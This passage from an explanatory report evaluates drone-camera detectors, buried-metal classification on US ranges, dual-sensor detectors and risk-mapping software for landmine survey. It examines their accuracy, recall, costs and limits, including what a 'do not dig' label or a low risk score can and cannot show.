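Adding thermal data to the colour images made almost no difference. A blend with 10% thermal scored 51.2% across the four types, against 51.1% for colour alone and 14.5% for thermal alone. This is a weak test of thermal imaging, because the thermal camera had about one twenty-fourth as many pixels as the colour camera. After a drone trial in Ukraine, however, Crowther and Shepel thought that infrared had improved detection for the teams that used it (*Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine*, 2024). Conditions also affected detection in the Kansas tests, where the average score was 50.8% on January afternoons and 29.3%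 at noon in May.

Models trained on images from both seasons scored 96.5% on the more lenient measure, compared with 84.6% for those trained on January images alone. This may be partly because the January set was much smaller. The test images came from the same site as the training images, and Gallagher and Oughton warn that models may need further training for other soils and vegetation.

A hyperspectral camera measures hundreds of narrow bands of light for every pixel, which can help to distinguish green plastic from green leaves. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compares a small neural network with four statistical methods, using the imagery from the Oklahoma field. The statistical methods compare each pixel's spectrum with a reference spectrum of the mine, and most also account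 for how the background varies. The network learned from labelled pixels on five PFM-1s, and the researchers tested all the methods on two more.

On those two mines, the network had an average precision of 0.814, compared with 0.691 for the best statistical method, the adaptive cosine estimator. The estimator scored slightly higher on another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), with 0.989 to the network's 0.982. AUC is the chance that a random mine pixel scores higher than a random background pixel.

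A detector can have an excellent AUC and still be close to useless. Over the larger region containing all the planted munitions, another statistical method, the matched filter, had an AUC of 0.994 but an average precision of only 0.043. The region has about 5.9 million pixels, of which 248 belong to PFM-1s. If a detector found all 248 but also reported one background pixel in a thousand, it would produce about 5,900 false reports, and only about 4% of its reports would be right. The biggest false alarms were the researchers' own ground markers. The neural network has no score for this larger region, and we can't tell from two mines in the same field and flight how often it would miss one elsewhere.

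The broadest comparison also comes from a single site, the Oklahoma field. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) covers nine kinds of sensor and grades each item by how clearly it appears in the data: as an anomaly, an identifiable anomaly, or an anomaly that could only be that item. Colour images revealed 94.8% of the surface items, more than any other sensor, but only 45.4% of the targets reached the top grade. Because the grades describe the images, 94.8% is closer to an upper limit for software that searches them than to a score any software has achieved.

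### What no camera can see

Better training could close much of the gap in results between Italy and the United States, but it would not help detect mines that leave no trace in the photograph.

In the Ukrainian trial, run by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the organisers laid out 27 real munitions without explosives in a simulated minefield of 1.44 hectares. The best team using only cameras found 78% of the surface items, but no team could reliably detect buried plastic ones with any sensor. The results for buried items were probably better than they would be in a real minefield, because the organisers had to put everything in place the day before testing began. Crowther and Shepel point out that freshly dug soil and dead plants probably revealed some of the buried items. Those clues may disappear after a season of rain and growth.

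Other sensors fill only part of this gap. In the Oklahoma comparison, handheld metal detectors and magnetometers found more than 95% of buried items containing iron but less than 10% of the plastic ones. Ground-penetrating radar on a cart found 55.6% of the buried plastic items, and radar on a drone found 18.2%.

Surface mines do not always stay on the surface. The designers of the Oklahoma field expected this, and *An Accessible Seeded Field for Humanitarian Mine Action Research* (2023) notes that scatterable mines may become shallowly buried with time. When Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues photographed the field a year after planting, vegetation had begun to hide some of the surface mines, and rainwater had flooded several objects. Some buried items had also reappeared, so a second flight over the same ground can reveal items that were not visible on the first.

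Survey teams can measure vegetation. Baur developed a model that uses plant height and other surface features to estimate what share of mines a detector would find in a given area. A team could use these estimates to choose the season for a flight and to record dense patches as unsearched, much as South Sudanese clearance teams must mark skipped ground on their maps.

Training on half-hidden mines should help a model detect them, and the relabelled SULAND images include those that a person could still identify. But when a PFM-1 spans only 12 pixels, partial cover leaves few of them visible. The labellers generally left out mines that were completely hidden or too blurred to identify, so these do not count as misses. Recall on such a benchmark therefore differs from detection probability, which counts all the ordnance present.

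The software may also encounter devices it was not trained to find. A detector with two classes can report a third kind of mine only by mistaking it for one of the two. If an unlabelled device appears in the training photographs, the network learns to treat it as background. Improvised devices are especially difficult because they can look like almost anything. Adding classes would help with known munitions, but not with devices that nobody thought to include.

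### Interpreting a find and an empty photograph

When an analyst confirms a mine in a photograph, a suspected area can be reclassified as confirmed, but the photograph does not show how far the contamination extends or whether the mine still works. The marked position is also inexact. The average error at Binghamton was 1.75 metres, so with similar accuracy, ground two metres from a marked point is not safe to step on.

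Even a detector with poor recall can be useful for finding contaminated areas, because scatterable mines are rarely laid alone. If 20 PFM-1s are in view and the software has an independent 14% chance of reporting each one, it has a 95% chance of reporting at least one, though the chance for a single nuisance mine is still 14%. Binghamton University presents its method as a first pass of this kind, to help decide whether an area should be treated as suspected of contamination.

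When a detector finds nothing in a photograph, the chance of a mine falls only modestly. Suppose a patch of ground has a one in 100 chance of holding a mine, and the detector has the 67.5% recall that RF-DETR-Large had in the United States. If any mine there would be visible, a photograph with no detections lowers the chance to about one in 300. If grass or soil would hide half of such mines, the chance falls only to about one in 150, and even a perfect detector could lower it only to about one in 200. If a dig costs $20 and a missed mine costs $2 million, leaving a signal in the ground makes sense only when the chance that it is a mine is below one in 100,000.

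Lekhak and colleagues recommend using colour-image detection to decide where to inspect first, but not to declare land safe autonomously. When the software detects no mines in a photograph, that is stronger evidence of their absence if the ground is bare, any mines would have fallen recently, and the detector's recall has been measured on similar land nearby. The plastic for a printed PFM-1 replica costs about a dollar, so a survey team could measure recall by scattering replicas on safe ground before a flight and counting how many the software finds.

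## Sorting buried signals: when software may say "do not dig"

Cameras are of little use for finding buried explosive ordnance, so teams rely on metal detectors and sometimes on ground-penetrating radar. On former military ranges in the United States, analysts use software to sort the signals from buried metal, and crews have left thousands of objects in the ground based on the results. The best-documented evidence on when to trust a "do not dig" label comes from those ranges, but much of it does not apply to minefields.

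### Why scrap resembles a mine

A metal detector sends a changing current through a coil. The coil's magnetic field induces small currents in any metal nearby, and these create their own field, which a receiver picks up. An ordinary handheld model turns this signal into a tone for the deminer. A large object deep down and a small one near the surface can sound much the same.

Many mines contain very little metal. Evans, Temple and Nelson's *The Detection Problem* cites a US intelligence definition from the 1980s that put the metal content of a "minimum-metal" mine at 2.46 grams. The Spanish P-4-B has even less, because its striker is plastic and its only metal is a spring and parts of the detonator. A detector sensitive enough to find so little metal will also respond to nails and shell splinters.

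Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the soil and records the reflections. It can detect plastic as well as metal because it responds to anything that contrasts with the surrounding soil. Rocks and roots also contrast with the soil, so radar produces false alarms too. In saturated ground, the pulses fade.

On US ranges, technicians using the traditional method already do some sorting by ear. They adjust the detector's sensitivity and judge which signals matter. *ESTCP Pilot Program Classification Approaches in Munitions Response San Luis Obispo, California* (Nelson, Andrews and Kaye, 2010) points out that the detector records no data, so nobody can review these decisions later.

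### From a signal to a dig list

Advanced geophysical classification replaces the tone with a set of measurements. The sensor has several coils facing different ways, so it can excite a buried object from several directions and record how the response fades over some thousandths of a second. The software then treats the object as a small temporary magnet:

m(t) = P(t) H

H is the transmitter's field at the object, m is the magnetism it induces there, and P is a three-by-three matrix that describes how strongly the object responds in each direction. Along the object's own axes, P reduces at each moment t to three numbers, β1, β2 and β3, which geophysicists call polarizabilities. To find them, the software guesses the object's position, depth, angle and polarizabilities, calculates the readings these would produce, and adjusts the guess until the calculated readings match the real ones.

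A mortar bomb is a long, thick-walled steel body. Its β1 is large, its β2 and β3 are smaller and nearly equal, and all three fade slowly. A shell splinter tends to have three different values that fade sooner. The calculation has already accounted for depth and angle, so the analyst can compare the curves directly with a library of curves from known munitions.

The analyst's product is a ranked dig list. It covers every signal, and each one falls into a group:

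| Group | Decision |
|---|---|
| Cannot analyse (the data are too poor) | Dig |
| Likely target | Dig |
| Cannot decide | Dig |
| Likely clutter | Leave |

A "target of interest" is anything that the people responsible for the site have agreed must be removed. The analyst chooses the stop-dig point, which is the boundary between the last two groups.

An earlier threshold determines which signals reach the list. At the former Camp San Luis Obispo in California, the survey team set this threshold at 11.3 millivolts for one sensor, the weakest signal the team expected from a complete 60-millimetre mortar bomb at 45 centimetres. A buried test item, the body of such a bomb without its nose or fins, gave 10.7 millivolts, so it never reached an analyst.

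### Three ranges where crews dug up everything

The US Department of Defense's Environmental Security Technology Certification Program (ESTCP) began testing this method on former ranges in 2007. Staff buried inert munitions, known as seeds, without telling the analysts where. After the analysts submitted their dig lists, crews excavated every signal, including those marked to leave. The results therefore show what a real clearance would have left behind.

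The table gives results from the first three sites. The figures for Camp Sibert in Alabama and San Luis Obispo come from Nelson and colleagues, and those for Camp Butner come from *ESTCP Pilot Program Classification Approaches in Munitions Response Camp Butner, North Carolina* (Andrews, Nelson and Kaye, 2011). The "standard cart" is the EM61-MK2, a common commercial metal detector on wheels. The other sensors were built for classification.

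| Site and sensor | Analyst | Harmless objects | Correctly marked to leave | Targets marked to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibert, standard cart | Parsons | 428 | 44% | 1 |
| Sibert, Berkeley UXO Discriminator | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 209 | 97% | 0 |
| San Luis Obispo, standard cart | Parsons | about 1,200 | 8% | 0 |
| San Luis Obispo, standard cart | NAEVA | about 1,200 | 42% | 2 |
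| San Luis Obispo, standard cart | Sky Research | about 1,200 | 54% | 0 |
| San Luis Obispo, MetalMapper | Geometrics | about 1,300 | 77% | 3 |
| San Luis Obispo, MetalMapper | Signal Innovations Group | about 1,300 | 77% | 6 |
| Butner, standard cart | NAEVA | about 2,100 | 29% | 6 |
| Butner, TEMTADS | Sky Research | about 2,100 | 90% | 0 |

Camp Sibert was a deliberately easy site. It held one type of munition, a large mortar bomb, so size alone was a good guide for telling munitions from clutter. Analysts using commercial sensors ruled out 45–70% of the clutter there, according to the SERDP-ESTCP website.

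At Camp Butner the smallest target was a projectile 37 millimetres across, and much of the scrap was fragments of larger shells, similar to the projectile in size and wall thickness. The standard cart's data barely distinguished the two. Even with a perfectly placed stop-dig point, NAEVA could have left only about 300 of the 2,100 harmless objects in the ground without also leaving a munition. The purpose-built sensors did far better at the same site.

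The San Luis Obispo rows show how much depended on the analyst. Parsons, NAEVA and Sky Research all worked from the same cart data. Parsons was too cautious about where to stop and would have left only about 100 harmless objects in the ground, when its ranking would have allowed it to leave about 550 before the first mistake. NAEVA went further down its list and would have left two 4.2-inch mortar bombs in the ground. Neither company could have known the right place to stop until crews had dug everything up.

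Analysts also choose which features to use, how many objects to allow for under one signal, and which signals to dig first as training examples. At Camp Butner, one team used software that assumed a single object under each signal. It did well on 98% of the munitions but had trouble with the last four. A later version that allowed for several objects solved the problem.

Experience also mattered. NAEVA's geophysicists had never worked with data from an advanced sensor before Camp Butner. They could not extract reliable features from nearly 350 of the MetalMapper signals, so those went on the list to dig, and the geophysicists still missed one target.

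### The munitions that analysts missed

Some of the misses at San Luis Obispo were debatable. The site team had counted broken, empty mortar bodies and rocket parts as targets, partly because finding one would alarm a member of the public. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the successful analysts reliably identified everything that posed an immediate threat, and that their errors involved partial rounds.

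That reading is generous, because NAEVA's two misses were not partial rounds. In another analysis, which used data from the TEMTADS sensor, the three missed targets included a mostly intact 60-millimetre mortar bomb. Nelson and colleagues themselves say any real clearance would have to classify it correctly.

The most instructive miss was a 37-millimetre projectile. Historical records and two trial excavations had led everyone to expect four other types of munition on the site. Both MetalMapper teams in the table marked the projectile to be left in the ground. The explanation given for lists that made this mistake is that the object looked too small to be a target. Analysts using the cruder cart marked it for digging. In a real clearance, the projectile would have stayed in the ground, and the MetalMapper teams would probably never have learned of their mistake.

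The seeds could not have revealed this weakness, since all 200 were of the four expected types. Seeds only test whether an analyst can find the kinds of object the organisers chose to bury. They are still essential, because crews found only 26 real unexploded munitions on the whole site, too few to measure a miss rate.

Weak readings caused many of the other misses with advanced sensors. One participant told the organisers that "if you collect high-quality data with these sensors, the decision makes itself". But somebody in the field had to notice when the data were not good enough.

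One team used an approach closer to present-day machine learning, letting an algorithm evolve its own rules from features of the raw signal instead of using a physical model. With 182 labelled examples, the algorithm correctly left about 300 harmless objects in the ground but missed three mortar bombs. With 438 examples, it left about 400 and still missed three. Nelson and colleagues found it difficult to say why without a physical interpretation of the signals. They advise scepticism towards "black boxes", methods whose criteria nobody can inspect.

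Results improved in later tests. Cazares, Ayers and Tuley (2017), in *Live-Site UXO Classification Demonstrations*, scored 538 dig lists from 19 demonstrations between 2007 and 2017. They report that by 2011 most organisations at most sites could identify every target while rejecting more than 70% of the clutter. However, for lists that had missed a target, their chart shows how much clutter could have been rejected if the best stop-dig point had been chosen afterwards. This is a fair measure of the ranking, but a clearance team has to choose the stop-dig point without knowing which buried objects are targets.

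### Leaving objects in the ground for real

The first full-scale removal to use the method with regulators' approval was at Camp Sibert. Parsons, the contractor, reports in *Geophysical Detection And Remediation Services* that it dug 16% of 8,350 targets, so about 7,000 stayed in the ground.

Fort Ord Cleanup's *Unit 23 Risk Reduction* (2019) describes a smaller job in California in more detail. Crews were about to burn off vegetation on a former range, and the aim was to remove large munitions near the surface that might explode in the fire. The survey picked out 1,279 signals. Analysts were confident that 1,037 were not targets and marked the other 242 for digging. The excavations recovered 85 large projectiles and 61 seeds. Another 25 validation digs found no targets.

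Twenty-five digs that found no targets are a useful check for gross error but a weak one for rare misses. If they were a random sample of the 1,037 signals, and 5% of those signals were targets, there would still be about a 28% chance of finding none (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28).

At Fort Ord, an object classed as "not a target" could still be dangerous, because the targets were only 155-millimetre projectiles and anything larger. Crews happened to recover two live high-explosive shells, of 105 and 75 millimetres, and the project recorded both as non-targets. That size limit makes sense when the purpose is to protect firefighters for a day, but it would be unacceptable on a field that a family is about to plough.

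### The current US rules

Organisations that do this work on US munitions sites need accreditation. Independent bodies assess them, whatever their size (CLU-IN, 2016). The latest requirements are in version 3.0 of a Department of Defense quality standard (2025). Army, Navy and Air Force officials signed it in August 2025, though its title page is still marked "Draft".

The standard treats whether to dig as the primary decision. Each organisation must name a project geophysicist, who is accountable for the technical work behind that decision, and a quality control geophysicist, who checks the work. Managers who do technical work may not check their own. Analysts must use validated software and take their reference curves from the department's munitions library. The organisation must have its own procedure for deciding what to do about munitions not in the library.

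Three checks continue throughout a project:

- The government buries seeds whose identity and position the contractor does not know.
- Analysts predict the size or shape of some objects they have marked as harmless, and crews dig those up to compare.
- For every object that crews excavate, the project geophysicist compares the prediction with what came out of the ground.

Unless the government made the error, a contractor that misses one seed must immediately halt the affected work across the whole project, find the cause and propose a remedy. The client and a Defense Department working group must accept the remedy before work resumes. If the same fault could affect other projects, including finished ones, the contractor must notify those clients too. NAEVA's two misses at San Luis Obispo were both seeds, so under this rule they would have stopped the job. Stacy's *Where's the MOO?* lists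 the handling of seed failures among the recently changed parts of the programme.

The standard also prohibits obvious forms of cheating, such as repeating a quality test until it passes or sharing information about the seeds. Contractors must keep their records for at least five years so that somebody can review an old decision if an unexpected munition turns up.

### Why this transfers poorly to minefields

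The method depends on a substantial piece of metal. The parameters β1, β2 and β3 describe the size, shape and wall thickness of a steel body, which a plastic mine with a spring and a detonator capsule does not have. Evans and colleagues state that the technique is not applicable to mines with little or no metal. Even the 37-millimetre projectiles that the standard cart failed on at Camp Butner are thick steel objects, and much easier targets than a P-4-B.

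Sorting signals also depends on knowing what to look for. US ranges have firing records, and teams can dig trial squares before they start. At San Luis Obispo, two trial squares yielded 369 objects, but three unexpected types of munition still turned up later. Fighters who lay mines may leave no records, and the makers of improvised devices follow no pattern that a library could include. Age can also change a munition's response.

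In September 1984, a Royal Engineers officer in the Falkland Islands concluded that "we really seek a mine detector linked to a computer". Such a system needs a database of signals from scrap and from mines in different soils and at different depths. Evans and colleagues say that no such database exists for demining. Building one would mean recording the signal, the detector's settings and the surroundings for each object that deminers dig up, including nails and other scrap.

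The advanced sensors in the early tests were bulky, and TEMTADS was two metres square. Somebody has to cut the vegetation before such a sensor can pass over the ground. People can usually do that on foot on a mortar range, with precautions, but it is more dangerous in a minefield because anti-personnel mines are designed to explode when someone steps on them.

Dense scrap also makes classification harder. Fort Ord Cleanup (2019) found classification viable up to 2,900 signals per acre, or about seven in every ten square metres, with efficiency falling above 2,100. The area chosen for the San Luis Obispo test had only 100 to 200 per acre. Deminers sometimes find so much metal that they stop using detectors and excavate all the topsoil, typically to a depth of 13 to 20 centimetres.

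The savings would also be smaller. Nelson and colleagues modelled a 100-acre range with 15,000 signals and estimated that MetalMapper could cut the cost from $1.4 million to about $400,000. They assumed $90 per dig, so digging made up nearly all of the original cost. At the $20 used earlier for a deminer's dig, excavating every signal would cost $300,000, which is the most any classifier could save.

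The US method is more promising for ordnance with a thick metal case, such as mortar bombs and artillery shells on old battlefields, provided there are no mines among them. Submunitions from cluster bombs are more difficult, and the programme had not yet tested the method on any when Nelson and colleagues wrote in 2010.

### Dual-sensor detectors

Some deminers already leave buried metal in the ground based on readings from a second sensor. A dual-sensor detector combines a metal detector and ground-penetrating radar in one handheld unit. The metal detector responds first, and the radar helps the deminer judge whether the object is more than a scrap of metal. A nail gives a strong metal signal but reflects little radar, whereas the body of a plastic mine does reflect it.

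The largest set of results comes from HSTAMIDS, a US-made detector that demining teams used in Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Kosovo between 2006 and 2021. Evans and colleagues give these totals:

| | Number | Per mine found |
|---|---|---|
| Metal signals | 33,437,336 | 588 |
| Signals investigated after the radar check | 1,816,199 | 32 |
| Mines found | 56,907 | 1 |

The radar check eliminated about 94.6% of the signals, which saved a huge amount of labour. These totals do not include how many of the 31.6 million rejected signals came from mines, and nobody can work that out from the signals that deminers investigated. At the earlier prices of $20 per dig and $2 million per missed mine, skipping the rejected signals would have been worthwhile only if fewer than about 316 of them came from mines. To stay within that limit, the detector could have missed no more than about one mine in 180.

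Performance elsewhere depends heavily on the soil. Rabie and Basto put the ratio of false alarms to real items at about 40 to one on coarse, dry soil that conducts electricity poorly. In less favourable ground, it may be between 100 and 1,000 to one, which is no better than the ratio for an ordinary metal detector. Dual-sensor units can also cost ten times as much and can require much more training, and most deminers still work without them.

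Evans and colleagues argue that no sensor can categorically identify which signals a deminer may ignore. That is true if "categorically" means without error. But the HSTAMIDS teams did leave signals uninvestigated, far more than were left on the US ranges. They lacked a routine as public and strict as the American one for finding out how often they were wrong.

### What an expert does with a detector

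The person holding the detector affects its performance as much as the electronics do. James Staszewski, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, showed this most clearly by studying experts who used the AN/PSS-12. The US Army had chosen this metal detector in 1991, and it had a poor reputation. Evans and colleagues recount that none of the candidate detectors in the selection trials could detect the low-metal targets, so the testers added steel to them.

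Staszewski watched how the experts worked, modelled their technique step by step, and built a training course around it. Soldiers using the same detector found far more mines after the training than before, especially low-metal mines. He later applied the approach to HSTAMIDS.

The experts judged a signal by its outline rather than by a single tone. They swept slowly, approached the signal from several sides, noted where the sound began and ended, and pictured the outline those points formed. Then they compared it with outlines they remembered from known mines.

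Much of this resembles what classification software does when it extracts features and compares them with a library. If a psychologist can write a skill down and teach it in a course, engineers can probably program at least some of it. Staszewski's work therefore gives only weak support to the idea that experts have an intuition no machine could share.

It does identify an advantage that the software on the US ranges lacked, which is control over how readings are taken. An expert who is unsure slows down, changes the angle and sweeps again, whereas an analyst's software works on readings somebody else has already taken. At San Luis Obispo, many of the misses came from readings that were too weak. A sensor that detected its own poor data and prompted a second measurement on the spot would provide some of that control.

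Deminers also use evidence that the detector's coil does not pick up. In February 1945, British army dogs found 112 improvised German mines in a Dutch minefield over three days, while handlers and engineers spotted another 433 by eye. Their commander gave much of the credit to visible signs and knowledge of the pattern of the mines. In US tests in 2008, experts noticed changes in the structure of the soil.

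People can learn this too. Researchers working for the US Army tested 78 people in the 1970s and concluded that skill at detection was probably learned and not a matter of aptitude. But a program that receives only coil readings cannot take into account disturbed soil or the spacing of mines in a row, however well it has learned to distinguish the steel in mines from scrap steel. A deminer who has found three mines a metre apart in a line has good reason to dig at the next metre, even if the software has labelled the signal there as scrap.

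## Risk maps that suggest where to survey first

A risk map divides a district into squares and scores each one for how likely it is to contain explosive ordnance. People lay mines for reasons, such as guarding a coca field or a smuggling route, so mined places tend to have features in common. The software uses these features to score each square, without examining the ground.

### From old records to a map

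*RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a risk-mapping system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built with UNMAS and the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines. They started with 15 municipalities in Antioquia, the Colombian department with the most recorded mine incidents. Demining there had finished, so the results were known.

The researchers divided the land into squares 500 metres wide and described each with 70 features. These include terrain, such as altitude and soil, and the distance to roads, schools, coca crops and the power lines that guerrillas often attacked. The most informative feature is the distance to the nearest past mine incident, based on a national database that goes back to 1990. For features that change over time, such as population, the researchers used figures from 2012 or earlier, because demining began that year.

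A square is labeled mined if it touches a confirmed hazardous area or a cleared area where deminers found mines, and mine-free otherwise. Only 1.6% of the squares are labeled mined.

A model trained in the ordinary way on these data leans heavily on one rule, which is that mines lie near past incidents. The rule is usually right, but it misses mines far from any recorded incident and raises false alarms around incidents where nothing is left. The researchers therefore used invariant risk minimisation, a training method that favours relationships that hold in several different settings, called environments. An environment could be a region, but here the researchers sorted the squares into "easy" ones, where the rule gives the right answer, and "hard" ones, where it gives the wrong one. Training then minimises

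Σₑ [ Lₑ(f) + λ · (dLₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here f is the model's output, Lₑ is its error in environment e, and w is a multiplier on the output. If the output already suits an environment, a small change in w doesn't reduce the error there, and the second term, the penalty, is zero. A model that relies too heavily on past incidents would do better with a larger w on easy squares and a smaller w on hard ones, so the penalty applies to both. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

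The result is a map that scores each square between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring squares are often scattered, and moving teams between them is expensive. *Identification of hazardous areas for priority landmine clearance* (Dulce Rubio, 2024) adds a step that picks the set of squares with the largest total reward within a budget. The total reward is the sum of the squares' scores plus a bonus for each pair, which increases with the two scores and decreases with the distance between the squares.

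Suppose the budget covers two squares. Two distant squares with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 total 1.1 and get almost no bonus. Two neighbours with scores of 0.5 each total 1.0 and get a bonus of up to 1.0, so the program will normally choose them. The resulting plan is workable, but it can leave out the highest-scoring square, which is a drawback where fighters scattered single nuisance mines.

### Results on land already cleared

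To test the model, the researchers hid one Antioquia municipality at a time, trained the model on the other 14, and scored the hidden one. They also trained it on all of Antioquia and tested it on five municipalities in Bolívar, another department. The table's last column is an average over all the mined squares.

| Test area | Model | AUC | Average precision | Mine-free squares ranked above a mined one |
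|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antioquia | Past incidents only, simple model | 0.864 | 0.171 | 227 |
| Antioquia | Past incidents only, neural network | 0.875 | 0.187 | 203 |
| Antioquia | RELand | 0.929 | 0.290 | 132 |
| Bolívar | Past incidents only, neural network | 0.900 | 0.131 | 322 |
| Bolívar | RELand | 0.937 | 0.104 | 247 |

Each square covers a quarter of a square kilometre. A team working down RELand's list in Antioquia would go through about 33 square kilometres of mine-free land before reaching an average mined square, compared with 57 with the simple model's list.

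Dulce Rubio's conclusion that RELand halves the time needed for clearance is too strong. The reduction is 42% against the simple model and 35% against a neural network that uses the same single feature. Dulce Rubio also treats the simple model as a stand-in for current practice, but real surveyors know more than the distance to the last accident. In addition, the measure is an average over mined squares, whereas the time needed to find every mined square depends on the one ranked lowest.

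In Bolívar, RELand had a higher AUC but a lower average precision than the model that used only past incidents. Mined squares are rarer there (0.42%), which lowers average precision for any model but does not explain why the simpler model scored higher on it. The difference may be chance, since there were only five municipalities and their results were very uneven. Still, it gives little support to the idea that the extra features and training make the top of the ranking more reliable in a distant region.

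### Three mines in Colombia

The field test took place in two Colombian municipalities that nobody had surveyed before. The researchers gave the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines a risk map and a list of priority clusters, and its field teams used them to draw up a first plan. The maps broadly matched what local experts expected. Dulce Rubio and colleagues report that communities in one municipality asked for priority in two areas that the model had also flagged. By November 2024, teams had found three mines in one of the prioritised areas.

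Finding the three mines mattered because they could have killed someone, but it is hard to interpret as evidence about the software. Dulce Rubio does not say how much ground was searched or how many prioritised areas turned out to be empty. The surveyors had no comparison area chosen without the map, and no search of low-scoring ground was reported. Because the maps agreed with the experts, the teams might have gone to the same place without them.

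A fairer test would have surveyors write down their own priorities before seeing the map. Teams would then visit the places that only the surveyors or only the map had prioritized. Dulce Rubio expected full results within six months, and also reports that a version adapted for Afghanistan suggested 81 areas for priority work. That figure doesn't show how many of those areas were found to contain explosives.

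### Following a line of mines

RELand is meant for choosing where to survey. Once deminers have found some mines, the positions of those mines are better evidence of where the rest are. Kischelewski, Guedj and Wahl built software that uses these positions (*RestoreAI*, 2025).

RestoreAI first groups mines that lie close together, up to 100 metres apart in the best version, and fits a straight line through each group. It then divides the ground into 25-by-25-metre tiles and measures each tile's distance from the line and its distance along the line from the group's centre. A statistical model trained on two other mined areas turns these two distances into a chance that the tile holds a mine. If a tile gets chances from several lines, the software combines them. For example, chances of 0.3 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

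The test used clearance records from an area of 1,260 tiles that contained 37 mines. A simulated deminer cleared one tile at a time, always next to ground already cleared, and the software updated its estimates every 25 tiles. The table shows how much of the area the simulated deminer had to clear to find a given share of the mines.

| Order of clearance | Half the mines | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
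| Random | 56% | 88% | 99% |
| Row by row | 46% | 86% | 95% |
| RestoreAI, straight lines | 39% | 60% | 72% |
| RestoreAI, curves | 42% | 70% | 85% |
| RestoreAI, curves and expert estimates | 38% | 71% | 94% |

The version of RestoreAI that fits straight lines found all the mines after clearing 24% less ground than the row-by-row method. Its share of mines found, averaged over the whole clearance, was 14 percentage points higher. When given estimates from demining experts, the version that fits curves found the first half of the mines sooner but took longer to find the last few.

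These large gains are over weak baselines. The row-by-row deminer follows the same route whatever it finds, whereas real deminers follow a pattern once they notice one. Kischelewski and colleagues acknowledge that their baselines probably do worse than real teams. They also had only 203 mines for training and testing combined, all from one conflict. The software offers no advantage until it finds a pattern, which took about 300 tiles in this test, and it cannot model the round clusters that aircraft leave when they scatter mines.

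The time saving also depends on stopping early. In the simulation, the last mine turned up after 72% of the ground had been searched, but a real team would not know that it was the last. If the team clears everything, RestoreAI changes the order of the work but not the amount. Stopping early would leave about 22 hectares unsearched because they did not fit the pattern. Managers faced a similar decision at the Cambodian site where 30 mines lay in one straight line.

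### What happens to squares with low scores

Dulce Rubio and colleagues intend RELand as an input to non-technical survey, not as a way to declare areas safe or unsafe, so a low score does not release any land. But if teams survey in order of score, people on low-scoring land wait longest. If a district has 400 squares and its teams can survey 40 a year, the people who farm the square ranked 390th will wait almost ten years. If that square's low score is wrong, they will live beside mines for all that time, and there will be no warning signs because nobody has mapped the hazard.

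Better models can reduce these mistakes but cannot eliminate them. Suppose ten squares look identical in the data and five of them are mined. Even a perfect model can only give each square a score of 50%, so someone has to survey them to find out which are mined. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2026) works out where surveying helps most. The paper, co-written by Dulce Rubio, uses data from RELand.

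For example, in Granada, one of the Antioquia municipalities, about 10% of the land units were contaminated. The researchers assumed there were enough demining teams for 10% of the units. When the teams were assigned using only the best model's scores, 39% of the chosen units were contaminated. When surveyors could first check 10% of all units, the figure rose to 70%.

The most useful units to check were those near the cut-off, where the result was most likely to change the decision. Above a certain score, checking first is no longer worth the expense. That score is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of sending a team, so it is 90% if a check costs a tenth as much. The calculation assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which overstates the accuracy of a survey based on interviews and old records.

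Because there were as many teams as contaminated units, the same percentages also show that scores alone missed 61% of the contaminated units, and scores with well-chosen checks missed 30%. Nobody would have visited the missed units, because their scores were too low for either a check or a team.

### Records of where people looked

Low scores are also the hardest to correct. An incident enters the database only if somebody saw it and could report it, so a remote valley can have many mines and few records. A model trained on those records will give the valley a low score, and if survey teams then stay away, they won't find the mines that would raise it.

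Suppose two valleys are equally contaminated, but the database has 20 incidents in the first and five in the second. A team makes ten visits a year, and half of all visits in either valley find mines. If every visit goes to the valley with more records, the totals after five years will be 45 and five, and the second valley will look even safer by comparison. If the team divides its visits in proportion to the records, the ratio stays at four to one. The team could then learn that the valleys are equally contaminated by comparing finds per visit, but only if it had also recorded the visits that found nothing.

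RELand avoids part of this problem because its mine-free labels come from municipalities where demining had finished, rather than from any place without incidents. But demining organisations in Colombia use the incident database to plan where they look. Past incidents and later finds may therefore agree partly because the incidents guided the search, and a model that predicts where teams searched would appear to predict where mines were. The labels also come only from places where teams could work. Kischelewski and colleagues raise a similar concern about regions too poor to support clearance, which produce little training data.

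The problem is worse where nobody has recorded which land is clear. *Desk-AId* (Cirillo, Solmaz and colleagues, 2024) used the outlines of 12,098 hazardous areas in Afghanistan but had no confirmed-clear land, so it treated random points elsewhere in the country as mine-free. Its best model reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.9, but the random points were often many kilometres from any known hazard and easy to tell apart from hazardous land. On points between 50 metres and 5 kilometres from a hazard, the score fell to between 0.49 and 0.57.

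They then trained models on mine-free points close to known hazards, reasoning that people had probably surveyed there. The best AUC in a remote area left out of training was 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A model can therefore score well on a national map but still be poor at drawing the boundary that a survey team needs.

Labels can also go out of date. In Colombia, UNMAS (2025) reported new contamination or incidents in 46 previously unaffected municipalities and in 27 areas once declared free of mines. A model trained on the old declarations would have learned to rate places like these as safe.

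One remedy is to reserve some survey visits for squares chosen at random, including those with low scores. The immediate gain is small. In Granada, random checks raised the share of correctly chosen units only from 35% to 39%. But without such visits, an organisation cannot measure how often its low scores are wrong.

### What people have to add

Survey teams can supply evidence that the model lacks. If a farmer shows them a crater in a square with a score of 0.02, the crater outweighs the score. The team should also add it to the database so that the scores of similar squares nearby can change. Villagers' reports that they have grazed cattle on a high-scoring hillside for years are useful in the same way.

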